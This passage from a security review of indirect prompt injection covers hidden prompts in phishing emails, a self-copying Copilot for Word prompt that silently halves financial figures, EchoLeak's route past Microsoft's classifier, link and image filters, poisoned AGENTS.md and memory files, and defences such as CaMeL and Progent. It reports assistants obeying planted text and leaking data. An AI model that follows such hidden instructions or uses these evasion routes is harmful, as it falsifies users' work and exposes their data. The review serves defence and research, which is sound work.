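Sublime calls this indirect prompt injection, but neither passage tells an AI to do anything. Barracuda, a competitor, calls the same tactic "text salting", an old trick against spam filters. Underhill (2026), in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*, reports that Barracuda counted more than a million such emails with retail themes between April and July. The amount of prompt injection by email in 2026 therefore depends largely on whether text salting is included. Bertiger and Wescott say the "headline" kind, with explicit instructions to an AI, makes up less than 1%, presumably of the injections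 they see.

The same defence works whatever the technique is called. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) recommends tools that can expose differences between the message a user sees and its source code. This is PhantomLint's method applied to email, and it works whether the hidden text comes from a romance novel or gives an instruction.

A month later, Sublime reported an attack closer to the kind that makes headlines. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes an email that invited people to review a document and led them through a Google address to a page that stole passwords. Below a long blank space was a passage that looked like data from the Edge browser about the user's open tabs, followed by sentences in the voice of an AI assistant, ending with a claim that the assistant ignored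 any embedded instructions. Scholten and Filar think the attacker wanted an AI scanner to mistake the passage for its own reasoning and overlook the scam.

The odd passage in the email contains no stock phrase about ignoring previous instructions, so a search like Khodayari and colleagues' could easily have missed it. Sublime's product flagged the email partly for that passage and partly for the redirect, the unknown sender and an unrelated email thread pasted at the bottom.

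The passage begins with what reads like a request to an AI about how to write the email's HTML for old editors, so the scammer may have used an AI assistant to write the email and pasted in part of the conversation by mistake. Scholten and Filar themselves mention other possible uses, such as a tracking marker. The intent behind another phishing email, sent to Gmail users, was just as unclear. According to TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, the person who found it could not say "with absolute certainty" that the strange text was meant for an AI.

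### Phishing emails written for assistants

Other messages target the assistant that summarises a person's inbox, and their hidden text can easily reach it. ReversingLabs reports that, in a test email built by the security company Forcepoint, the user could not see 472 of the 1,009 characters sent to the summariser.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises a real campaign of this type that Barracuda described in October 2026. The sample email looked internal, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and came from a public-sector domain that reputation filters tended to trust. Its attachment was password-protected, and the message contained the password. If the recipient ignored the email, the hidden prompt could get their AI assistant to present it as genuine or urgent.

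Barracuda describes what the prompt could do, but Mascellino reports no case in which an assistant did it. Barracuda also didn't say how widespread the campaign was. Older tools often can't look inside a locked file like the attachment.

Barracuda's other examples include an invoice with a hidden block that told the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's bank details. The company recommends that a person approve any such change and that software strip hidden elements and invisible characters from emails before they reach an AI.

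Later that month Sublime Security published a similar case. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails sent mostly to financial controllers. They contained invoices for around $88,000, fake earlier messages from the company's own executives and an offer of a 10% discount that was about to expire. The attacker hid an instruction for email agents in two ways, setting it in white type one pixel high and writing it in invisible Unicode tag characters.

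### One rule for invisible characters

A pattern rule for tag characters can produce false positives, even though ordinary email hardly ever contains them. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a signature that Microsoft wrote to find hidden prompts in email. The first version flagged any message with a tag character. It repeatedly flagged harmless messages that included the flag emoji for England, Scotland or Wales, because those emoji contain tag characters.

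With the flags excluded, most of the remaining hits were harmless traces left by security products and mailbox providers, or messages from researchers testing the technique. The number of hits then jumped from about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day, and peaked at 2.37 million in a single day.

The messages were phishing emails offering business loans. Microsoft's researchers looked at a sample and found no instructions to an AI. The sender had put a single invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding", so that a filter searching for the word wouldn't find it but people could still read it. The same trick had become famous as a way to get text into a model without people seeing it.

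Microsoft (2026) reports that other layers of its email protection flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. These layers included sender and link reputation, authentication checks and trained classifiers. Microsoft sells this protection and the figure is its own, but the campaign was large and repetitive, and its domains had names like variations on "capital boost funding", so the older methods had many other signs to detect.

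Microsoft recommends removing invisible characters from text before filtering it, which rejoins the pieces of "funding". Removing them before the text reaches an AI assistant would also remove an instruction like the one in the October invoices.

The corrected signature was excellent at detecting abusive email, but during the campaign almost none of the messages it flagged contained the hidden prompts it was meant to find. The difference doesn't matter for mail filtering, since a filter can block both. But anyone who counted every hit as a hidden prompt would have reported more than a million of them on 9 February, when there may have been hardly any.

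## Reported incidents with poisoned documents

Most of the well-documented cases are demonstrations by researchers who attack their own accounts, where they can trace a hidden prompt to its effect. Companies that sell email security can show that people send such prompts, but they rarely learn whether an assistant followed one. Several of the demonstrations involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs.

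### A Word document that passes on its own prompt

Måløy (2026), in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, describes an employee preparing a financial report with Copilot for Word. The employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website, unaware that an attacker has compromised the site, and gives it to Copilot as source material. The analysis contains a prompt in small white type on a white page. Copilot drops the formatting, so the prompt reaches the model as ordinary text.

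Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, built a working version of this attack. According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, his prompt contained an instruction to halve every financial figure in a quarterly report and another to copy the prompt into the new document and conceal it. The second instruction was worded as if it were about tracking sources and keeping the text readable. Copilot followed both without notifying the user.

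The falsified report could then infect other documents. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that the attack kept working without the original file, because the new document had its own copy of the prompt. Copilot can also find the infected file without the next victim choosing it, because it can search a user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, for relevant material.

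Smith, in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, points out that nobody has shown the attack starting when a person simply receives, previews or opens the document. It starts when Copilot uses the file. A sandbox that only opened the document in Word would therefore have nothing unusual to record, as with the CV. Smith also notes that Måløy's report contains no evidence of anyone using the attack against a real organisation. The attack wouldn't require unusual working habits, though, because drafting one report from another is a normal use of Copilot. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*, puts the number of paid Copilot seats at 30 million.

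### Two fixes in 144 days

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, with videos and the exact prompts. Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March and released a redesigned editing feature on 3 April. On 9 April Måløy found that his original prompt no longer worked, but he got past the feature the same day with a new prompt that included the instruction to manipulate financial figures. Microsoft's second fix, on 14 July, upgraded the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The next day he reproduced the whole chain on the newer GPT-5.6.

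He published on 28 July, after two extensions of the usual 90-day wait, while the attack still worked. He described the mechanism because, he argued, companies can't guard against a risk they haven't heard of, but he withheld the wording of his prompts.

Microsoft told reporters that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher", but Måløy wrote that he could still reproduce the attack with every current fix in place. Both statements can be true if Microsoft meant only the prompts he had sent. Regardless of how the April fix worked, it had the same weakness as a signature because it stopped the reported example but not a reworded one.

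The July result is harder to interpret, because the upgrade could be a large improvement and still fail. If the older model followed such a prompt half the time and the newer one followed it one time in fifty, a determined researcher could still defeat the newer one within a day. Neither Microsoft nor Måløy seems to have published a retest since July, so it is unclear whether the attack still works.

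Måløy thinks the problem is hard because a model has to read a document to judge whether it is hostile, and by then the document has already influenced the judgement. In his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." He also argues that a separate detector would have the same problem, since it would need to be roughly as capable as the model it protects. One reply, which also applies to the theorem by Ball and colleagues, is that a company can pay for a filter that strong, and an attacker would then have to fool both the filter and the assistant with the same text.

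His argument also covers only detectors that interpret the text. A program that reports white letters on a white page doesn't have to understand them, so their wording can't influence it. Word's Document Inspector tool finds text formatted with Word's "hidden" setting, but Smith cites Microsoft's guidance that it doesn't detect white text on a white background.

At least two companies that sell anti-malware software, Gridinsoft and Malwarebytes, wrote about the attack, but neither reports scanning an infected document. They couldn't easily have tested Måløy's original, because he hadn't released the prompt. Smith, writing for Gridinsoft, says that a clean malware result doesn't prove that every sentence given to an AI assistant is trustworthy. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) says the attack needs no macros or traditional malware. It explains how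 to switch Copilot off, including through a setting in Malwarebytes' own product, but names no detection for the attack. Switching Copilot off stops the attack on that computer, but the user loses the feature.

### Compared with a macro virus

These incidents have precedents in the Word macro viruses of the 1990s. Concept, which spread widely in 1995, ran when someone opened an infected document. It copied its macros into Word's default template, and from there into other documents that the user saved. Wazzu, which appeared the next year, quietly corrupted documents by moving words around and inserting "wazzu" at random.

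| | Word macro virus | Måløy's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What spreads | A small program stored in the file | Sentences in the document's text |
| What executes it | Word's macro interpreter | Copilot, following its language model's output |
| When it acts | When someone opens the document | When Copilot uses the document as a source |
| Where the copy goes | Word's template, then other documents | The document that Copilot is drafting or editing |
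| What a scanner could match | The macro's code | The exact sentences, or text in the colour of the page |

Antivirus tools might be able to catch the attack in the last row. According to Malwarebytes, Copilot appended the full prompt to each new document. If every copy keeps the same wording, an antivirus engine with a signature for one of its sentences could find all the infected files in a company, much as it could find every copy of Concept. A signature wouldn't help in the same way with a one-off sentence in a CV, because there are no other copies to find. But somebody has to discover the first infected document before an analyst can write the signature, and an attacker could ask Copilot to reword the prompt each time. Rewording is also a risk for the attacker, because a careless paraphrase might lose the instruction to copy the prompt.

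Cleaning up infected files is harder than finding them. Deleting the white text stops the document from infecting others but leaves the halved figures in place. Smith therefore recommends restoring an earlier version known to be good and pausing the sharing of every document that Copilot derived from the infected one. That requires a record of which documents came from which. Måløy suggests that Copilot list the sources and the model's edits in each file it generates, which would make an infection traceable, though it wouldn't prevent one.

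A macro is also much more dependable than a prompt. Word's interpreter runs the same code in the same way each time, whereas a model may ignore the instruction, or halve the figures and forget to copy the prompt. Whether the infection would spread through a company depends on how often the copying works. Let *n* be the average number of later documents that people write with Copilot using one infected document as a source, and let *p* be the chance that Copilot copies the prompt into each of them. On average, one infected document then produces

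*R* = *n* × *p*

new ones. If *n* is 3 and *p* is 0.2, *R* is 0.6, and each original infection leads to an average of only 1.5 further infected documents, counting every later generation, before the chain dies out. If *p* is 0.5, *R* is 1.5 and the number can keep growing until people notice or run out of documents to write. This is a crude model, since some documents are reused far more than others, and a popular template could infect many files even when the average is low.

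Måløy's demonstration shows that *p* is greater than zero, but not whether a real company's *R* would be above or below 1. Finding that out would take many repeated trials and a record of how employees reuse documents. "Worm" is a fair name for what the prompt can do, but nobody has yet seen it spread on its own through an organisation.

### EchoLeak and the exits from Copilot

Other attacks on Copilot were designed to steal information. EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, began with an email to an employee, who didn't have to click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot searched for relevant material and could retrieve the attacker's email along with confidential files. The email's instructions then made Copilot include some of the confidential information in its answer, in a form that sent it to the attacker.

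Aim had to get past four defences. The first was a Microsoft classifier that detected prompt injection. Aim evaded it by writing the email as if it were advice to the human recipient, with no mention of Copilot or AI. The second was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it missed an alternative way of writing a link in Markdown, just as a firewall rule for `OR 1=1` missed `OR 2>1`. The third was a filter on images, which had the same gap. Images are more useful to an attacker than links because a browser loads them without a click. Aim put the stolen information in an image's address, so that requesting the image would send the information to the attacker. The fourth was a list of approved places from which the page could load images. Aim got past it by using a Microsoft Teams service on the list that would fetch an outside address on request.

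Of these defences, only the classifier was meant to detect the attack in the email itself. The email's wording disguised the attack, and the email contained no hidden sentence addressed to an AI. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text wouldn't have helped either if the recipient could read every word.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers before Aim published, and said that the flaw had not affected any customers. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that the underlying problem needed either ad hoc controls or a new design that separated trusted instructions from untrusted data more clearly. Aim sold protection for AI systems, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but its attack did work on a widely used product.

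Security researchers knew about leaks through images before EchoLeak. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, which covers a later chain of Copilot flaws that Microsoft has since patched, traces the method to a 2023 attack on Bing Chat. Microsoft was the first company to acknowledge and address it, and the makers of Claude, ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Google's Bard followed. Two years later, EchoLeak used the same method to leak data from a newer Microsoft product.

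The security researcher Adam Logue found another way to extract data, using an Office document. According to BeyondMachines, the document contained hidden instructions that took effect when a user asked Copilot to summarise it. These made Copilot collect recent company emails and build a diagram with Mermaid, a tool that turns short text descriptions into flowcharts. Logue made the diagram look like a login button, and clicking it sent the encoded emails to his server. Microsoft responded by removing working links from Copilot's diagrams.

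Neither Aim nor Logue seems to have scanned the malicious email or document with an antivirus engine. A scan would have revealed little about the later steps. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so an endpoint monitor on the employee's computer can't observe what it retrieves there. The monitor might record the final request, but in EchoLeak that request went to a genuine Microsoft address.

Willison's term "lethal trifecta", which Embrace The Red adopts, helps explain why Microsoft could repair these flaws more easily than the one in Word. An assistant is at risk of leaking data when it has access to private information, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails, even if the model still follows the attacker's instructions. Copilot doesn't need clickable flowcharts, so Microsoft could remove them with ordinary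 software without having to stop the model from following malicious instructions.

The Word attack changes a document that the user has asked Copilot to write, so it doesn't need to send anything out. Blocking that action isn't an option, because Copilot has to be able to write documents. A program could compare each figure in a new report with its source and flag the differences, but some differences may be legitimate, such as when a report converts currencies, adds up quarters or corrects an error.

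Måløy's earlier work includes both kinds of harm. iTnews describes three ways he used instructions hidden in external emails to manipulate Copilot in Outlook. One changed meeting times in a daily summary. Another inserted internal material into replies addressed to the attacker. The third used a made-up software tool result to make Copilot report that the organisation was under cyberattack. Microsoft's fix works fully only if customers switch on a setting in its email service that labels messages from external senders. The mail system adds the label, which the sender can't edit and which doesn't depend on how the attacker words the prompt.

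### Files that agents read as orders

Copilot is supposed to treat a document as source material, so an attacker has to get the model to treat part of it as an instruction. Some files are already meant as instructions. Programmers leave guidance for coding agents, such as how to build and test a project, in a text file commonly named AGENTS.md. Many agents load this file automatically when they start work in a folder.

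Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, reported a case in October in which agents ran malware because of a malicious AGENTS.md file. The attacker had little need to hide the instructions in white text, because few people read an AGENTS.md file before each session and an order to run a program is normal there. Training a model to rank instructions by their source may not help much, because this file would rank fairly high. It is safer for an agent to load instruction files only from projects that the user has approved, much like restricting macros to trusted folders.

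The older tools may still catch an attack like this, because it ends with a program on the user's computer. As with the "Yahoo Finance" skill, an antivirus engine could recognise known malware even after missing the instructions that led to it, and endpoint monitoring could react to what the program did. The route was not new, since Aim had used coding agents to run malicious code on developers' machines before EchoLeak, according to Fortune.

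Haiou, a package that came to attention in November 2026, altered an agent's standing instructions to insert advertisements. Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (2026) warns that "prompt adware" can manipulate an agent's instructions and behaviour, and could put a company's sensitive data at risk. Anyone who can edit standing instructions to promote a product could also edit them to weaken a safety check or copy files elsewhere.

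Changing a standing instruction also makes the effect last. A poisoned CV influences the assessment of one candidate, whereas a changed instruction file can affect every later task. Even if an antivirus engine deletes the package that made the change, the altered sentence may remain, and the agent will keep following it. That sentence is hard to identify as malicious, but the edit is easy to detect. A computer has few such files and they seldom change, so endpoint software that already tracks configuration changes could alert the user whenever a program edits one, without judging the new wording.

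There seems to be no published antivirus result for either the rogue AGENTS.md file or the Haiou package. The result for Haiou would depend on whether the vendor treats unwanted advertising as malware and whether its engine examines the code that edits the instructions.

### Attempts on real users

Some of the best evidence of attempts on real users involves an assistant's memory, the notes it keeps from one conversation to the next. In a demonstration that Måløy disclosed in June 2026, a malicious web page caused the "Summarise with Copilot" feature to save an unwanted memory. According to iTnews, the memory persisted across the user's web and work sessions until they deleted it by hand. Microsoft fixed this for every customer, with no action needed on their part.

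Some companies were already trying something similar for profit. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies and calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning." Clicking a website's "Summarize with AI" button opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which includes instructions beyond summarizing the page. In Microsoft's invented example, the prompt plants a note that a certain cloud provider is the best one to recommend for business investments, so a finance chief who asks the assistant for advice weeks later gets a biased answer.

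Here the attackers are ordinary companies looking for customers, and antivirus engines have no infected file to scan. The prompt is in the link itself, where a pattern rule can inspect it unusually easily. A rule could search for links to well-known assistants that contain a word like "remember", but it would have the usual drawbacks of a phrase search.

Microsoft's figures count attempts but don't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note, or whether anyone bought something as a result. Måløy's and Aim's demonstrations trace each step from the message to the harm, but under conditions the researcher chose. A researcher can also keep trying until an attack works, then publish the success without reporting how many attempts it took. Repeated attempts made a large difference in the tests of Claude Opus 4.5.

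A company could measure its own risk by putting a harmless marker instruction in a few hundred test documents, having its assistant process them in the usual ways, and counting how often the marker appeared in the output. It could first send the same documents through its email gateway and antivirus engine and record every alert.

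## How AI-based detectors and permission limits compare

Microsoft tried to stop the Word attack by redesigning a feature and then by using a better model, but Måløy got past both. Other defences include AI detectors that judge what a text means, and designs that prevent an agent from carrying out a hidden instruction even when its model tries to follow it. A company can also clean files before any model reads them. Published results are hard to compare because detectors are scored on files, models on how often they obey, and permission limits on actions.

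### Detectors that judge meaning

A semantic detector can be a trained classifier or an LLM judge. Developers train a classifier on many texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. It gives each new text a score, such as 0.93, and the system blocks the file if the score is above a cutoff chosen by the operator. A lower cutoff catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless files. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model given a prompt that describes what to look for, followed by the suspect text. It returns a verdict and often a reason. The operator can change what a judge looks for by editing the prompt, whereas changing a classifier requires new examples and retraining. However, a judge usually takes much more computation.

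AI-based detectors can recognise paraphrased malicious prompts that no pattern rule matches, though not reliably. Prompt Guard, a classifier, caught only about a quarter of the PDFs with injected prompts in CrackedPDFs.

Google uses both AI-based detectors and permission limits to protect Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office programs (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). It learns of new attacks from its own testers, automated attack software, paid outside researchers and public reports. Google reproduces each attack and uses an AI system to generate many variants. It retrains its classifiers on some of the variants and tests them on the rest. It also rewrites the prompts of its LLM-based defences and trains Gemini to ignore malicious instructions.

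Pattern rules are still useful in a system built around AI because engineers can add them faster than they can retrain a model. Google therefore makes urgent repairs with ordinary software. It can use a regular expression, a type of pattern rule, to block text of a known form. Other fixed rules clean up web addresses, restrict which tools Gemini can use one after another, or require the user to confirm an action.

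Google measures each defence by simulating attacks with and without it. Gavish gives no results from these tests, saying only that Gemini has become "significantly more adept" at disregarding injected instructions. Many of the test attacks are variants of ones Google already knows, so a defence that scores very well might still fail against a new kind of attack.

VirusTotal's AI feature, Code Insight, looks for contradictions within a file. *Applying AI Analysis to PDF Threats* (VirusTotal, 2025) describes how it checks whether a PDF's internal structure and visible page make sense together. One PDF was a fake demand from a German debt collector acting for Amazon. It contained no scripts, and every other engine passed it as clean. Code Insight flagged it mainly because the demand gave a Bulgarian bank account. In a fake notice about a pay rise, Code Insight decoded a QR code and found a link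 to a site unrelated to the company's payroll.

These scams were aimed at people. Comparing a PDF's internal structure with its visible page seems well suited to finding white text too, but VirusTotal gives no example of a hidden prompt caught this way. It describes only successes and gives no count of misses or false alarms. People were uploading about 100,000 new PDFs a day, and Code Insight processed only a selected share of those that came through the public website.

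### Text written for the detector

Unlike a hash signature, an LLM judge has the same weakness as the recruiter's model. Its prompt contains both the operator's question and the suspect file, so an attacker can write an answer to the question into the file. A classifier doesn't follow instructions, but its score depends on the file's wording, so an attacker can look for wording that lowers it.

Fooling a judge does less damage than fooling an agent. A judge without tools can only return a wrong verdict, and the file then goes on to the assistant as it would have without the judge. The company is worse off only if it relied on the judge and dropped some other check.

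Malware authors have already tried to mislead AI-based detectors with hidden instructions. In June 2025 someone uploaded a program named Skynet to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that it contained a passage telling any AI that examined it to drop its task and report that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. The program seemed unfinished, since it displayed the private files it collected instead of sending them anywhere. The test covered one crude attempt on two models, so it doesn't show how often a better attempt would work.

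Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale. In March 2026 the company, which runs customers' programs on its network, found a script whose comments included thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers in several languages. Its researchers then added varying numbers of similar comments to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and asked seven models to classify the scripts, using 18,400 requests in total.

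One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the scripts without added comments but only 67% with 20 comments added. Adding far more comments often increased detection instead. At 1,000 comments, another cheap model flagged 91% of the scripts, apparently because it treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. A few comments hardly changed the detection rate of one flagship model, but 1,000 raised it from 67% to 76%.

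Cloudflare also reports that detection was worst when the comments made up less than 1% of a file, at 53.3% compared with an average of 67.3%. File size may explain this more than the comments do. Comments are most likely to fall below 1% in a long file, and the models did badly on long files with or without comments. The models detected nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over three megabytes. Separating the two effects would require comparing files of the same size.

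Every script in the test was malicious, so the results don't show how many harmless scripts the models would have flagged. A model that called everything malicious would have scored 100%. Cloudflare also doesn't name the models, which makes the experiment hard to repeat.

The result for long files may matter more for documents than the result for comments, since a judge could also overlook one sentence in a 300-page report. A byte signature works as well on the last page as on the first, provided the engine scans the whole file. Some flagship models also returned garbled text or refused to answer when a script contained 1,000 comments or more. A system that blocks files only on a verdict of "malicious" will let such a file through, so it is safer to hold any file without a readable verdict.

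Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often than these figures suggest. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve published defences, including detectors, in which such attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

### Models trained to ignore planted instructions

Developers also train the model to use a document's contents without obeying instructions in it. They publish test results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety released with the model. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 as an agent were in resisting prompt injection during coding, computer use and web browsing.

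The table below collects figures from four sources. VentureBeat covered the coding tests of Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covered the system card for Opus 5. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported results that OpenAI released in October. The last two rows come from *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT consultancy ctsd.

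| Model | What the test measured | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt by an attacker that adapts | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same, with safeguards around the model | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General injection test, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General injection test, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
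| GPT-6 Sol | Direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection through files, emails and web pages | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection, in ctsd's comparison with GPT-6 Astra | 4.8% |

Opus 5 has reported attack success rates of 0%, 2.0% and 4.8% in different tests, so a single figure for a model means little unless the test is specified. The 0% is impressive, given that VentureBeat reports a 31% hijack rate for the browser agent on Opus 4.8 before safeguards engaged. But a true rate of about 2% could still produce no successes in 129 scenarios. The Decoder also describes the result as resistance in Anthropic's own software, so safeguards around the model may explain part of it. A company that connects the same model to its own tools might not get the same protection.

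Only the indirect figures apply to hidden prompts in files. GPT-6 Sol failed nearly 300 times as often on indirect injection as on direct injection, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model. This may be because a model can ignore a user's attempt to override the developer, but has to use a document's contents to do its job. If the 2.87% indirect failure rate held for real attacks, someone who sent a file with a hidden prompt to 1,000 assistants could expect about 29 successes.

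The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security. Its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, tests attacks on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark in which any attack has worked on Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a reason to advertise a difficult test, but if it is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resisted every attack in the other known benchmarks and failed against at least one of the harder attacks in *FrontierBreach*.

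Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the table is already slightly out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appeared in September. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that card, notes a further improvement against indirect injection. The review also lists a relative weakness, accepting claims of authorisation that the model can't verify, like the one in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund email. Mythos 5.2, reviewed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the models in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November.

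All these tests concern instructions, not false claims like the ones that Liu and Ming hid in PDFs.

### Limits outside the model

Permission limits are based on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey an attacker. David C, applying Willison and Bista's rule about dropping privileges, says a model processing an email from a random outsider shouldn't have access to privileged tools.

Narisetty and colleagues compare the rule with Biba's 1977 integrity model, in which a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level of trust and may no longer change anything above it. This protection is strong but indiscriminate. An assistant that loses its tools whenever it opens an email from outside can summarise the email but can't do much about it.

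CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is meant to keep more of the assistant's abilities. It uses two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. A reading model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted files and emails. Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the program, labels each piece of data with its origin and who may see it, and checks those labels before any tool call.

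This is the closest equivalent so far to a parameterised query. The plan's steps are fixed before the stranger's text arrives, so the text can supply a value but can't add a step. The interpreter still needs the labels because a value can also do harm. If the plan includes sending a report, for example, the interpreter can refuse to send it to an address that came from the stranger's file.

Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 agent tasks and 629 attack cases. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was built to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two indirect ways to leak information, one of which relies on whether a step causes an error. They didn't try to prevent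 attacks that only produce misleading text, such as a false summary.

The planning model never receives the file's contents, so its next step can't depend on them. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this restriction by letting the reading model send back a few types of data: whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these can contain a sentence written by an attacker. The reading model can also put free text in a sealed variable, which the planning model can pass along without reading.

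They built three agents, each with and without this protection.

| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks succeeded, unprotected | Attacks succeeded, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Software bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The scheduling agent arranged meetings by email for 100 simulated pairs of people. In the attacks, the other person asked for private details from the user's calendar, and the unprotected agent sent them in 63% of cases. In the protected version, the reading model reduced each email exchange to a list of time slots. This did not make the agent less useful, because the time slots were nearly all that the planning model needed.

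Bug reports were harder to reduce to numbers and fixed choices. The reading model could pass on a category of bug, a file number and a range of lines, but not the reporter's explanation of what went wrong, so the protected agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. How much this design hurts performance therefore depends on how much of the necessary information fits into that format.

The zeros in the table follow from the design, and the experiments checked that the software worked as intended. But the zeros apply only to injected commands. The shopping agent's reading model scores each customer review from 0 to 10, and a hidden instruction could still change that score. Jacob and colleagues use the median score, so one doctored review among many has little effect. A recruiter can't do the same with a CV, because all of its text comes from one applicant.

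Sealed text could also reach the planning model later. When the scheduling agent adds a meeting, it includes a description taken from the other person's emails. The planning model doesn't read the description then, but it might read it in the calendar while arranging another meeting. Unless the software still treats the saved description as untrusted, this would be a new version of Anley's second-order injection.

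### One attachment, with and without a limit

Suppose a purchasing manager receives a PDF quotation from an unknown supplier and asks an email assistant to put the delivery date in the calendar. The PDF contains an instruction in white text to find a rival supplier's contract and forward it to an outside address. The assistant has tools to search files, send email and edit the calendar.

Without a limit, the attack can proceed as follows:

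1. An antivirus engine scans the PDF and correctly finds no malware.
2. The application extracts the text, including the white sentence, and adds it to the assistant's prompt.
3. The model requests a search for the contract and then an email to the outside address.
4. The application carries out both requests, because the manager has permission to search files and send email.
5. The model adds the delivery date to the calendar and tells the manager that the task is finished.

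A semantic detector might stop this at step 2, and a well-trained model would probably ignore the sentence at step 3. If both fail, nothing else will stop the attack.

With a design that combines CaMeL's fixed plan with restricted data types, the same file has a different effect:

1. The planning model receives only the manager's request. It writes a plan to open the attachment, get the delivery date and create a calendar entry.
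2. The reading model receives the PDF's text, including the white sentence. It has no tools, and its answer must be a date.
3. Ordinary software checks that the answer is a date and creates the calendar entry.

The reading model may still try to follow the white sentence, but it can't search for the contract, and the plan contains no step that sends an email. The worst it can do is return the wrong date, because the software rejects any answer that isn't a date. The software can also record each rejection. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls because attackers will probably need several tries, and rejected answers could give a similar early warning.

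The rule about dropping privileges would be stricter if the company applied it literally. An unknown supplier can't add events to the manager's calendar, so after reading the supplier's PDF the assistant couldn't either. It would display the date, and the manager would have to add it.

The protection weakens if the manager instead asks the assistant to read the quotation and do whatever the supplier needs. The action then depends on the file's contents, so nobody can fix the plan in advance. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like this the deepest open problem for permission limits. In existing designs, the user has to approve the action, but someone who approves dozens a day may stop reading them carefully.

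If the manager asks only for a summary, a permission limit protects the contract but not the summary. White text could still get the reading model to describe an expensive quotation as the best offer.

### What an outside test found

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues published a test of Progent, another permission limit from 2025. Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. Unlike CaMeL, it can work with an existing agent without changes to the agent's code. Ordinary software enforces the rules, but an LLM writes them for each task and can update them as the agent works.

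Progent's developers had reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The new test used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to act as the agent and to write the rules. It covered eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo simulated applications, and the researchers ran the whole test three times. They also tried an attack aimed at the LLM that writes the rules.

| Application | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, Progent | Adapted attacks succeeded, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
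|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (team messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
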